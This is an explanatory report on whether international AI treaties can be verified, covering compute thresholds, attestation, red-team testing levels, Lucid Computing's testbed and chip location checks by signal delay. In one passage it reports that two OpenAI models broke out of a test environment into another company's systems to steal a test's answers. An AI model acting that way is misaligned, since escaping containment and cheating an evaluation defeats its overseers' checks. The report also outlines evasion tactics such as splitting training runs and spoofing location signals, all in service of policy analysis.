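# Can AI treaties be verified? What technical demonstrations show so far

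## The objection that AI agreements cannot be verified

Verification means checking whether the other parties to an international agreement are complying with it. For nuclear weapons, this has involved satellite photographs, seismometers and inspectors who count missiles. For advanced artificial intelligence, it would involve finding out what another country's computers have been calculating. A common objection to any treaty on AI is that no state could do this to a rival that wanted to cheat. Engineers and researchers have begun to answer this objection with demonstrations, which are working tests of particular checking methods, some in laboratories and some at real sites.

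Suppose two rival states, such as the United States and China, sign a simple agreement that bans any training run above a set number of FLOP unless the state declares it. A training run is the long computation that builds an AI model from data. Using the finished model to get answers is called inference. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Each state is both a prover, which operates the chips and may want to cheat, and a verifier, which checks the other state, either alone or through an international inspectorate.

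Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines almost the same agreement and stresses how little it requires. Neither side has to stop or even slow down, and each only gets warning of what the other is building. Other proposals go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI, with FLOP limits on training and a system for tracking chips. States that cannot check the modest agreement could not check the stricter one either, so the modest one is a fair test.

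### Why the rules attach to chips

AI models come from data, algorithms and computing hardware (often just "compute"). People can copy data and algorithms in seconds and carry them out of the building, sometimes from memory. Chips are physical objects, so they can't be copied this way. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that very few firms can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture.

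The best-known rule of this type was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the US government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the threshold still gives a useful sense of scale. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and training might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster of 30,000 would need a little over three months. Newer chips are several times faster, which reduces these figures, but a run of this size is still an industrial project with a large electricity bill.

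A FLOP count is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and some recent models gain ability by computing longer at inference, without a new training run. Daley accepts this and defends the threshold as a warning indicator that will need regular revision. The objection is about whether anyone can check a threshold, which is a separate question from whether the threshold is a wise rule.

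### Five claims in one objection

"You can't verify it" bundles together several claims that call for different answers.

1. *A state can disguise its declared work.* The same chips can train a model, run one, or simulate the weather. A prover could report a run as half its real size, or report training as inference. It could also cut one big run into a thousand small jobs, each far below the threshold, and spread them across several data centers. Harack and colleagues note that even an observer with plenty of data on hardware use struggles to tell one type of work from another, and that is when nobody is trying to hide anything.

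2. *A state can hide compute.* Showing a verifier 100,000 chips is easy. Showing that there are no others is much harder, and a secret data center would make honest declarations about the known ones worthless.

3. *Checking exposes secrets.* To confirm the size of a run, a verifier might want to see the training code, the data, or the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and usually its owner's most closely guarded secret. Even a list of where the chips are is sensitive if an army depends on them.

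4. *The two sides cannot both trust the checking equipment.* A monitoring device of the verifier's making could double as a listening post. A device of the prover's making could lie. Opening it up to look does not settle the matter for the most advanced chips, because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can examine the full structure of such a chip without destroying it.

5. *Detection comes too late.* With 60,000 chips, the run described above takes seven weeks. Afterwards the developer can copy the weights to other sites. A system that finds the violation at that point, in Daley's words, "provides information, not a warning."

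### The objection at its strongest

Vice President J. D. Vance gave the popular version of this objection in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. He asked whether China would pause if the United States did, and raised the prospect of Americans ending up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. On its face, this is a worry about trust that better verification tools should relieve.

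Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring problems explain why arms limits have historically been exceedingly rare, even though they would save both sides the money spent on an arms race. An agreement needs enough transparency to assure each state that the other is complying, but transparency also shows a rival where a state is weak. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can give the verifier enough transparency without endangering itself, and often it can't. On this account, a state may refuse inspectors without having broken any rule. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he was concerned that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers planning an attack.

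To judge how severe this trade-off is for AI, Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays put and looks like nothing else, so an inspector can count silos by satellite without learning much more. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector must enter a working factory full of trade secrets. A data center has some features of both. The building and its power lines are easy to see, but the same machines inside may run a commercial product, an intelligence analysis and a military program. A verifier who sees chip inventories and network traffic also learns how fast the prover could mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

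Daley adds that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better AI strengthens this cycle because a rival can store compliance records that seem uninformative now and analyze them later with more capable models. How much doubt a government will accept is also a political choice, as the negotiators of the nuclear test ban discovered.

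The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defense think tank, objects more broadly that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against treating a model like a warhead, but it is weaker against a rule requiring large training runs to be declared, because inspectors can count chips and measure energy use. A harder problem, which Daley concedes, is that if a lead in AI turns out to be decisive and lasting, the leader has no reason to give its rival any warning, and no verification tool can make it want a deal. Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about verification, admit that on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute.

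### The tools behind the replies

Most replies to the objection rely on a few techniques from computer security. The easiest way to see what these techniques do is to follow one declared run.

Before or during the run, the prover makes a *commitment*. It feeds the material it wants to fix, such as the training code or a saved copy of the half-trained model, into a mathematical function that returns a short string of characters, a digital fingerprint, which it gives to the verifier. The fingerprint does not reveal the material, but any change to the material would produce a different fingerprint. If a question comes up a year later, the prover produces the original, and the verifier computes its fingerprint and compares it with the one it was given. A match shows that nobody has altered the material since the commitment, but not that the material was an honest record to begin with.

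*Re-execution* tests whether the prover's declaration is honest. Someone reruns part of the declared computation from the committed code, data and starting point, and checks whether it gives the recorded result. This requires a computer that both sides trust, because whoever does the rerun handles the prover's secrets.

A chip can also produce an *attestation*, a statement about its identity or the software it is running, signed with a secret key inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. But the attestation can be trusted only if the secret key stays secret, and the prover has the chip in its own building, with as much time and laboratory equipment as it wants to extract the key. A *secure enclave* is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Two states could agree on a checking program, use an attestation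 to confirm that the enclave is running exactly that program, and release only the answer. The industry calls this confidential computing, and some leading AI chips already have it.

A *zero-knowledge proof* uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a statement about hidden data is true, while revealing nothing else about the data. In principle, a prover could show that running the code behind one fingerprint on the data behind another produced a certain model, without disclosing the code, the data or the model. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training it describes, which is a serious handicap when the training already takes 10²⁶ operations.

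### What the three main surveys conclude

Harack and colleagues deliberately use pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss, that algorithms will improve fast, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. They also assume that the prover will cheat whenever it can avoid being caught. Under these assumptions, they judge that rules about data center computation, the category that includes the example agreement, cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain mostly unverifiable even then.

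In their scheme, equipment in the prover's data center produces commitments to everything the chips compute. The prover later sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both states have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, test it against the rules, and release only the verdict. The commitments could come from the confidential computing features of existing chips or from new devices in the network cables. Harack and colleagues prefer equipment outside the chip because new chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. They think engineers might design, build and deploy external devices after as little as several months of focused work. That estimate looks optimistic, since they also admit that many questions about the network scheme's difficulty, cost and timing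 remain unanswered.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about dates. They consider only large operations, with thousands of chips running for months, and want to confirm both that declared uses are reported truthfully and that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, and two use devices attached from outside (network taps and sensors for quantities such as power use). The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully built. But they expect a determined state to be able to get around the three technical layers until research has advanced substantially, and they don't say what year that might be. The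 human layers could start soon, but how well they would work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

The earliest of the surveys, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, though the vast majority of the methods need years of research. Early verification would rely on physical access. A chip that securely reports its own location is still a research project, but inspectors can already walk into a data center, count the chips and put up cameras. To restrict what the chips can be used for, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data the cables between them can carry. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large volumes of data, while a chip answering questions in text sends out very little.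 Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves and throttle the connection to everything else. The group could still serve a finished model, but training alone at the H100 rate used above, it would need about sixty years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

This kind of access cannot replace everything. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computers needed for re-execution "a tall order", and they rate the central task of the example agreement, showing that known chips are not secretly doing a large training run, as difficult overall. They also assume substantial political will, without which inspectors would not be admitted. Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data center chips in 2023, and Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections infeasible at that scale. They would have inspectors do an initial check of each site and then make random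 or targeted visits.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off affects physical access less than one might expect. An inspector walking through a data center can see racks, cables and the layout of the building, which is roughly what they are there to check, but cannot see weights or code. Harack and colleagues therefore think that AI inspections could be easier to accept than the missile inspections of the Cold War, provided that states keep their AI chips away from military equipment. The trade-off is more severe for the locations of military chips and for the computation itself.

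The agreement among the surveys should be discounted somewhat. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Harack survey, and Miles Brundage is an author of both that survey and Baker's, so these are not three independent opinions. All of them rest on reading, discussion and analysis. They explain how a system could work, but Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

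### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For some years, mainly specialists discussed whether AI agreements could be verified. Then in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and one outcome was a plan for government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that make those talks fragile. It also notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

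On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies publicly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. All of them signed as employees, without committing their companies. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next.

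The statement followed a security breach that appears to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the AI companies, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (2026). OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Even so, the signatories are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. By September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments of their own, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses.

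*Pacing the Frontier* does not specify the tools. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, suggests tools that could prove that a set of chips is doing only inference, that a model in use is the same one that passed its safety tests, or that training is following agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is also assembling a pilot system on real AI chips. As late as November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, wrote that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more research and testing before the two countries could agree on arrangements.

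## What a demonstration has to show

A verification method can be nearly ready to use but barely tested against cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI chips on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". One of them is workload classification, inferring from measurements whether a chip is training a model, running one, or doing something else. Ansari rates it deployable today if the operator cooperates, but lower if the operator disguises the work. As of April 2026, no one had systematically tested the method against deliberate evasion.

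An agreement between rivals needs adversarial-grade assurance, which is confidence that a check will work even when a well-funded state that physically controls the equipment tries to defeat it. No single test can provide this, but some come much closer than others, so it helps to sort them into five levels.

### Five levels of demonstration

A level 1 demonstration shows that the method works when the operator is honest. For example, a company trains a model on a rack of chips and tells the engineers testing a power sensor exactly what it is running, and the sensor correctly reports training. The engineers learn that training produces a detectable power signal, what the sensor costs, and whether it slows the chips down. The test is worth doing because many ideas fail at this point, but nobody has tried to fool the sensor yet.

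Level 2 adds tests against cheating that the method's designers devise themselves. For example, they might pause a training run at random moments so that its power use looks like customer traffic. They know the design best, so they can find the obvious holes quickly. But an attack they didn't think of while designing the system probably won't occur to them during testing, and they have an incentive to stop once the system withstands their attacks. Some designers ask for outside attacks early. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which proposes a monitoring system built around network taps, invites readers to criticize the design before anyone tests it in a laboratory. This can catch errors of logic but not physical faults, such as a badly fitted cable.

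At level 3, the method survives an independent red team, a group of testers who try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. They try attacks that its designers didn't think of. If they fail, how much that shows depends on who they were and what access they had. A failed attack by two consultants with two weeks and a network connection is weak evidence that the method would withstand a state that can cut open chips in its own laboratory. Daley therefore wants such tests to follow threat models (written descriptions of what the attacker can do) agreed on by the parties beforehand. He also asks for disclosed funding and independent replication.

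A level 4 trial takes place in a working data center, where chips fail, technicians move cables, software updates change how the machines behave, and customers run jobs that nobody planned for. It shows whether the method works under these conditions and whether the operator finds it acceptable. The levels are cumulative, so a trial at a working data center is still a level 1 test if nobody there tries to cheat.

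At level 5, rival states test the method jointly and both accept the result. Only this level deals directly with the problem of equipment that neither side trusts, because each side's experts can examine and attack it. A precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A joint test still leaves some doubt, because a state that finds a way to beat the equipment has a reason to keep it secret until after the treaty is signed. Acceptance can also be fragile, even among close allies. The United States and the United Kingdom sponsored a practice warhead dismantlement in 2010 and 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the participants' confidence in the process was easily disrupted.

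### How far a success should move a skeptic

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain method would hold against a hostile state, and then a demonstration succeeds. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, compares how likely the success was if the method is secure with how likely it was if the method is insecure:

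$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{secure})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{insecure})}$$

A 20% chance that the method is secure is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With an honest operator, a secure method might pass 95% of the time, since even good equipment sometimes breaks. An insecure method might pass 90% of the time, because nobody is exploiting its flaws. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06. That raises the odds to 0.26 and the skeptic's belief that the method is secure from 20% to 21%.

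A strong red team would find the flaws in most insecure methods. If only 10% of insecure methods survived its attack, compared with 90% of secure ones, the ratio would be 9, and the skeptic's confidence that the method is secure should rise from 20% to 69%. Every row of the table starts from 20%.

| Test the method passed | Chance of passing if secure | Chance of passing if insecure | Skeptic's belief afterwards |
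|---|---|---|---|
| Honest operator | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Attacks by its own authors | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Strong independent red team | 90% | 10% | 69% |

After a real test, people will mostly argue about how likely an insecure method was to pass. A skeptic who thinks the red team would miss a fatal flaw half the time, because a state has better laboratories than the red team, should raise their confidence in the method only to 31%. A report of a failed attack is therefore of little use unless it includes the attackers' budget, time and access.

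Selective publication also weakens the evidence. Suppose that three equally strong teams attack the method independently, and the developer reports only a team that failed to break it. At least one team would fail to break an insecure method 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³) and a secure one almost every time. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 3.7, and a skeptic who knows that the developer hides bad news should be only 48% confident that the method is secure.

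### A thousand alarms a day

A method that is hard to fool can still be useless if it flags too many honest operators. If inspectors check 100,000 chips once a day with a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of honest chips, they get 1,000 false alarms a day when nobody is cheating. If 100 of the chips are doing forbidden work and the classifier catches 99 of them, the inspectors get 1,098 alarms that day, and about 9% are real.

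Making the classifier less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes cheating harder to detect. A better remedy is to add a second kind of measurement. If it also wrongly flags 1% of honest chips, and its errors are independent of the first measurement's, only about 10 honest chips a day will fail both checks. But the errors are often related. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and an unusual job of that type might also trigger a false alarm from a network sensor on the same day.

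The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, relies on this sort of cross-checking. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that IAEA analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as news reports, the agency's own databases and tips from other governments. If one source shows something odd, that is a reason to check the others before accusing anyone.

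A violation also has to be large, which makes it easier to detect. A hundred H100s would need about 80 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so nobody will break the example agreement with a hundred chips. A cheater who used 30,000 of the 100,000 chips would need a little over three months. Even if the classifier caught only one in ten of those chips, inspectors would see about 3,700 alarms a day instead of 1,000 for that whole period, and they could investigate the increase without checking each alarm.

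A competent cheater knows this too, and would disguise the work until its chips set off alarms no more often than honest ones, so the daily total would stay at 1,000. A demonstration therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate with honest operators at a real site and the detection rate with people trying hard to hide. Measurements of either rate are scarce. Ansari found no published study that quantifies false alarms when regulators monitor power use to detect training, and calls for such figures before they rely on the method.

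### How much certainty is enough

Even a method that has survived strong attacks and produces few false alarms will miss some cheating. Someone has to decide how much is tolerable, and nuclear verification offers more than one standard.

The IAEA sets numerical goals for detection. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its "timely detection" goal depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to notice a diversion within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

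For the example agreement, the significant quantity would be 10²⁶ operations, and timely detection would mean detecting the run before it ends. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100s would finish the run in 29 days, so the IAEA's one-month goal would be slightly too slow. Newer chips would shorten the run further. The significant quantity would also need revising as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of material needed for a bomb changes slowly.

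Another problem with borrowing the IAEA's figures is that they come from safeguards, while the example agreement belongs to arms control, even though much of the monitoring would happen inside private companies. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, complains that people who apply nuclear lessons to AI treat the two practices as interchangeable. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civilian nuclear program is really civilian. In arms control, each party judges whether the other is keeping to the agreement, by whatever means they have negotiated.

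American governments have judged arms control treaties by the standard of "effective verification". In 1988, when the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, President Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze said this meant that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant Soviet violation in time to respond and deny the Soviets the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker added in 1992 that verification should also reveal patterns of smaller violations. This is relevant to AI treaties because a prover could split one large run into many small ones.

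This standard tolerates minor cheating, but it requires early detection. A state that discovers a rival's secret training run must still have time to respond usefully, such as by demanding an inspection, imposing penalties, or starting its own run. If its only real option is to start its own run, and assembling the chips would take six months, then verification that gives two weeks' warning is not effective.

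Near-certainty is the most demanding standard, because it requires that no violation of any size go unnoticed. Samore (2018), in *North Korean verification*, rejected it even for North Korea. He thought that any system for eliminating the country's nuclear weapons would probably involve some uncertainty, and that this might be worth accepting. Ansari similarly argues that verification hardware should reveal tampering, as IAEA safeguards do, because tamper-proof equipment is too much to ask. That is a sensible engineering target, provided that the verifier sees the evidence in time and acts on it.

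Panda and McKeon argue more generally that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. This is harder for governments when a technology's possible consequences are worse. Fear of a Soviet first strike persistently shaped American strategy, and the equivalent fears in AI are of a rogue superintelligence or an adversary that crosses some key threshold first. With such fears, uncertainty about what an adversary can do encourages harmful reactions. If governments demand an impossible standard of verification, they will have no check at all, even though an imperfect one would reduce that uncertainty.

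The opposing argument is that a single violation of an AI treaty could matter far more than a few hidden warheads, which change little when both sides have thousands. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might offer nothing comparable. If one undeclared run could give its owner a lasting advantage, for example by automating AI research, the first missed violation might be decisive. Every violation would then be militarily significant, and effective verification would have to detect violations with near-certainty.

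Whether this is persuasive depends on how small a decisive training run could be and on what the honest state gave up when it signed. If a decisive run takes 30,000 chips for three months, a system that overlooks a few hundred chips is still good enough, but it won't be if algorithms improve until a few hundred chips are enough. Under the example agreement, the honest state gave up only some secrecy and kept training its own models. If a run goes undetected, that state misses a warning it wouldn't have had without the agreement either, though it might also have relaxed too much. Under a halt, the honest state has stopped training while the cheater pulls ahead, so it could reasonably insist on far more assurance.

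A halt, however, can be verified by cruder means. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, the technical tools would allow the data centers to turn back on.

Governments should set a standard before the test results come in, specifying how large an undeclared run the system must catch, how fast, and with what probability. Otherwise, as Daley warns, opponents can raise the standard each time engineers meet it.

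### Lucid Computing's testbed

One project is trying to reach levels 3 and 4 together. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the startup's 18-month effort to fit monitoring equipment to two servers, with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will keep doing live work. The equipment is meant to support claims about where the chips are, what jobs they are running, and which model they have loaded.

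Each server gets a controller board that starts up first, checks the server's built-in software, and signs the power readings. The processors produce attestations of the software and the model. Network hardware limits and measures the traffic without keeping its contents. Another computer in the cluster compares these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. A cheater would have to make several signals agree with a false list, which should be harder than forging a single signal.

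The institute decides how the red team will attack, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. The team's targets include the memory chips that hold the servers' built-in software, the attestations, the power readings, and hidden channels in the network traffic. The team may also physically tamper with the equipment. Because the institute also runs the cluster in its own building, its testers should be in something like the position of a cheating state. Before testing begins, Lucid and the institute are to agree on rules for publishing the results, including negative findings. In the invented example above, whether negative findings were published made the difference between 48% and 69%.

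One of the project's easier targets is to estimate the chips' computation from their power use to within 10% of benchmark results. That would be accurate enough for a treaty, since a run 10% over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but by itself it is a level 1 result. Detecting chips moved without permission, or traffic above the agreed limit, is a more relevant test if the red team is trying to hide them. Lucid also promises to fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find, but the testers would then need to attack the fixed system again.

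Lucid Computing states that the design is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and nobody has worked out how to scale the design to 100,000. It also cannot detect chips the operator never declared. A good result would put the method at level 3, with a small-scale version of level 4.

Lucid has not named the institute or the government that funds it, or said who is paying for the testbed. Amodo describes the red team as government-funded but does not name the government either. This falls short of the funding disclosure Daley asks for, which matters because Lucid sells verification services and would benefit from a pass. Lucid closed a $13 million funding round on November 4, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), and plans to spend part of it on a dedicated verification cluster, but nothing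 connects that money to the European project. The testbed has no published results yet.

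## Locating chips by signal delay

A state that declares a training run has to say where the chips are, and the verifier can check that they are still there by sending a chip a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. Most work on this method has the narrower purpose of enforcing export controls. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules, so American officials want to know when a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia, for example, has left the country.

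GPS can locate a device to within a few meters, but, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data center. They are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that faking them can cost as little as $200. People have also long manipulated systems that work out a position from nearby wifi routers or cell towers. The study therefore recommends locating chips by signal delay.

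### From a delay to a distance

The verifier, or someone it trusts, runs a server, called a *landmark*, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as it does for an attestation, and returns the signature. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature. The number has to be new each time, because otherwise the prover could record one answer, store it on a computer near the landmark, and move the chip.

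If the whole exchange takes a time *t*, and the chip spends a time *p* of that computing its signature, the signal spent *t* − *p* traveling there and back. The distance *d* from the landmark to the chip therefore has an upper limit:

$$d \le \frac{c\,(t - p)}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond (ms). If the signal traveled for 10 ms there and back, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in an optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km.

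Only the speed of light gives a limit that no equipment can beat, because the verifier doesn't control how the prover's signals travel. Most internet traffic runs through fiber, for which the limit would be 1,000 km. But a radio link through the air carries signals at almost the full speed of light, so a chip 1,400 km away could respond in under 10 ms, and a verifier who assumed fiber would wrongly place it within 1,000 km. The error could be larger if the verifier assumed typical internet speeds, which congestion and roundabout routes reduce further. IAPS warns that a prover could beat those speeds with dark fiber, private cable that carries no other traffic.

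The verifier should be equally cautious about processing time and subtract only the least time the chip could possibly need. If it subtracts 4 ms for the signature and the prover finds a way to sign in 3 ms, the calculated maximum distance will be 150 km too short.

A prover can always make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look nearer, because the chip can't sign a number it hasn't received. A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is close, while a slow one proves very little. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip that takes 20 ms could be up to 3,000 km away, or close by on a slow connection.

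The method's usefulness depends on geography. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a Hanoi landmark within about 1 ms to show that it was still in Vietnam. Ordinary network delays could easily push the response past that limit, and honest operators would then fail the test.

Each landmark gives a circle, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If two landmarks 2,000 km apart each get an answer in 10 ms, the overlap is a lens about 1,000 km wide and 2,200 km long. More landmarks, especially closer ones, shrink the area. A prover who adds delay makes one or more circles bigger, which can enlarge the overlap, but the overlap always contains the chip's true position.

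This guarantee fails if the verifier treats a delay as an estimate of the actual distance instead of an upper limit, as some location software does. This gives a much smaller area when everyone is honest, but a prover could shift the chip's apparent position by delaying its answers to some landmarks more than to others. For this sort of reason, IAPS separates locating any chip anywhere from showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. It thinks the first task has several unresolved problems, but that the ability to do the second is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

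### A prototype and a product

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia H100 AI chips, using servers from Google's commercial cloud service. If rented servers are good enough, verifiers do not need to build a landmark network from scratch. The article does not identify the team, give the accuracy, or mention any attempt to fool the system. Based on that description, this is a level 1 demonstration, evidence that an H100 can answer timed challenges when its operator cooperates.

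Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, a product that works at a much larger scale. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The company confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The software uses both server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Converge Digest reports that the part operators install is free and open source, so they can inspect its code.

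On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will expand its export control program by requiring "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies can then show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to, or what happens to operators that refuse.

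A hundred thousand chips is less than 3% of what Nvidia shipped to data centers in 2023 alone. The tool relies on attestation, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older H100 and H200. Until now, operators have installed the software voluntarily, so the coverage figure is evidence that it runs reliably for people who want it to work. The new requirement will bring in some operators who may have something to hide. If Nvidia or BIS publishes the results, including false alarms, they will be far more informative than the number of chips covered.

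### What it would cost and how accurate it would be

IAPS estimated in 2024 that signal timing could locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the network. It said a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The top of that range is about the price of 400 H100s at $30,000 each, so cost is not the main obstacle.

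In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separately judged that location checks could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET prefers a central system of timed challenges, or "pings", run by an independent body that BIS has certified. One organization would also be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if it changes hands several times.

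In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise described to Emily Tavenner the comparison behind this advice. His team assessed whether methods ranging from GPS to video tours of data centers were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but because it held in every scenario, it is fairly strong evidence about relative cost. CSET still wants some inspections, mainly to follow up suspicious results.

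CSET also thinks the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 ms, so a timing error of that size is enough for one data center to be mistaken for a neighboring one. Another shortcoming is that location does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia without moving them. Feldgoise adds that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

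Signal timing also reveals little about chips on a ship or in a warehouse, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The paper rates timing as highly effective and not invasive, although new to export enforcement. Transformer reports that chips usually disappear in transit, but the system would detect a problem only when a chip failed to report from its destination. By then the chip might be in China, or it might be broken or still in its box because the data center was behind schedule.

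Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the charges, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied serial-number labels to satisfy inspectors after the real machines had gone. Such a replica could not have answered a ping unless someone had also copied the real chip's key.

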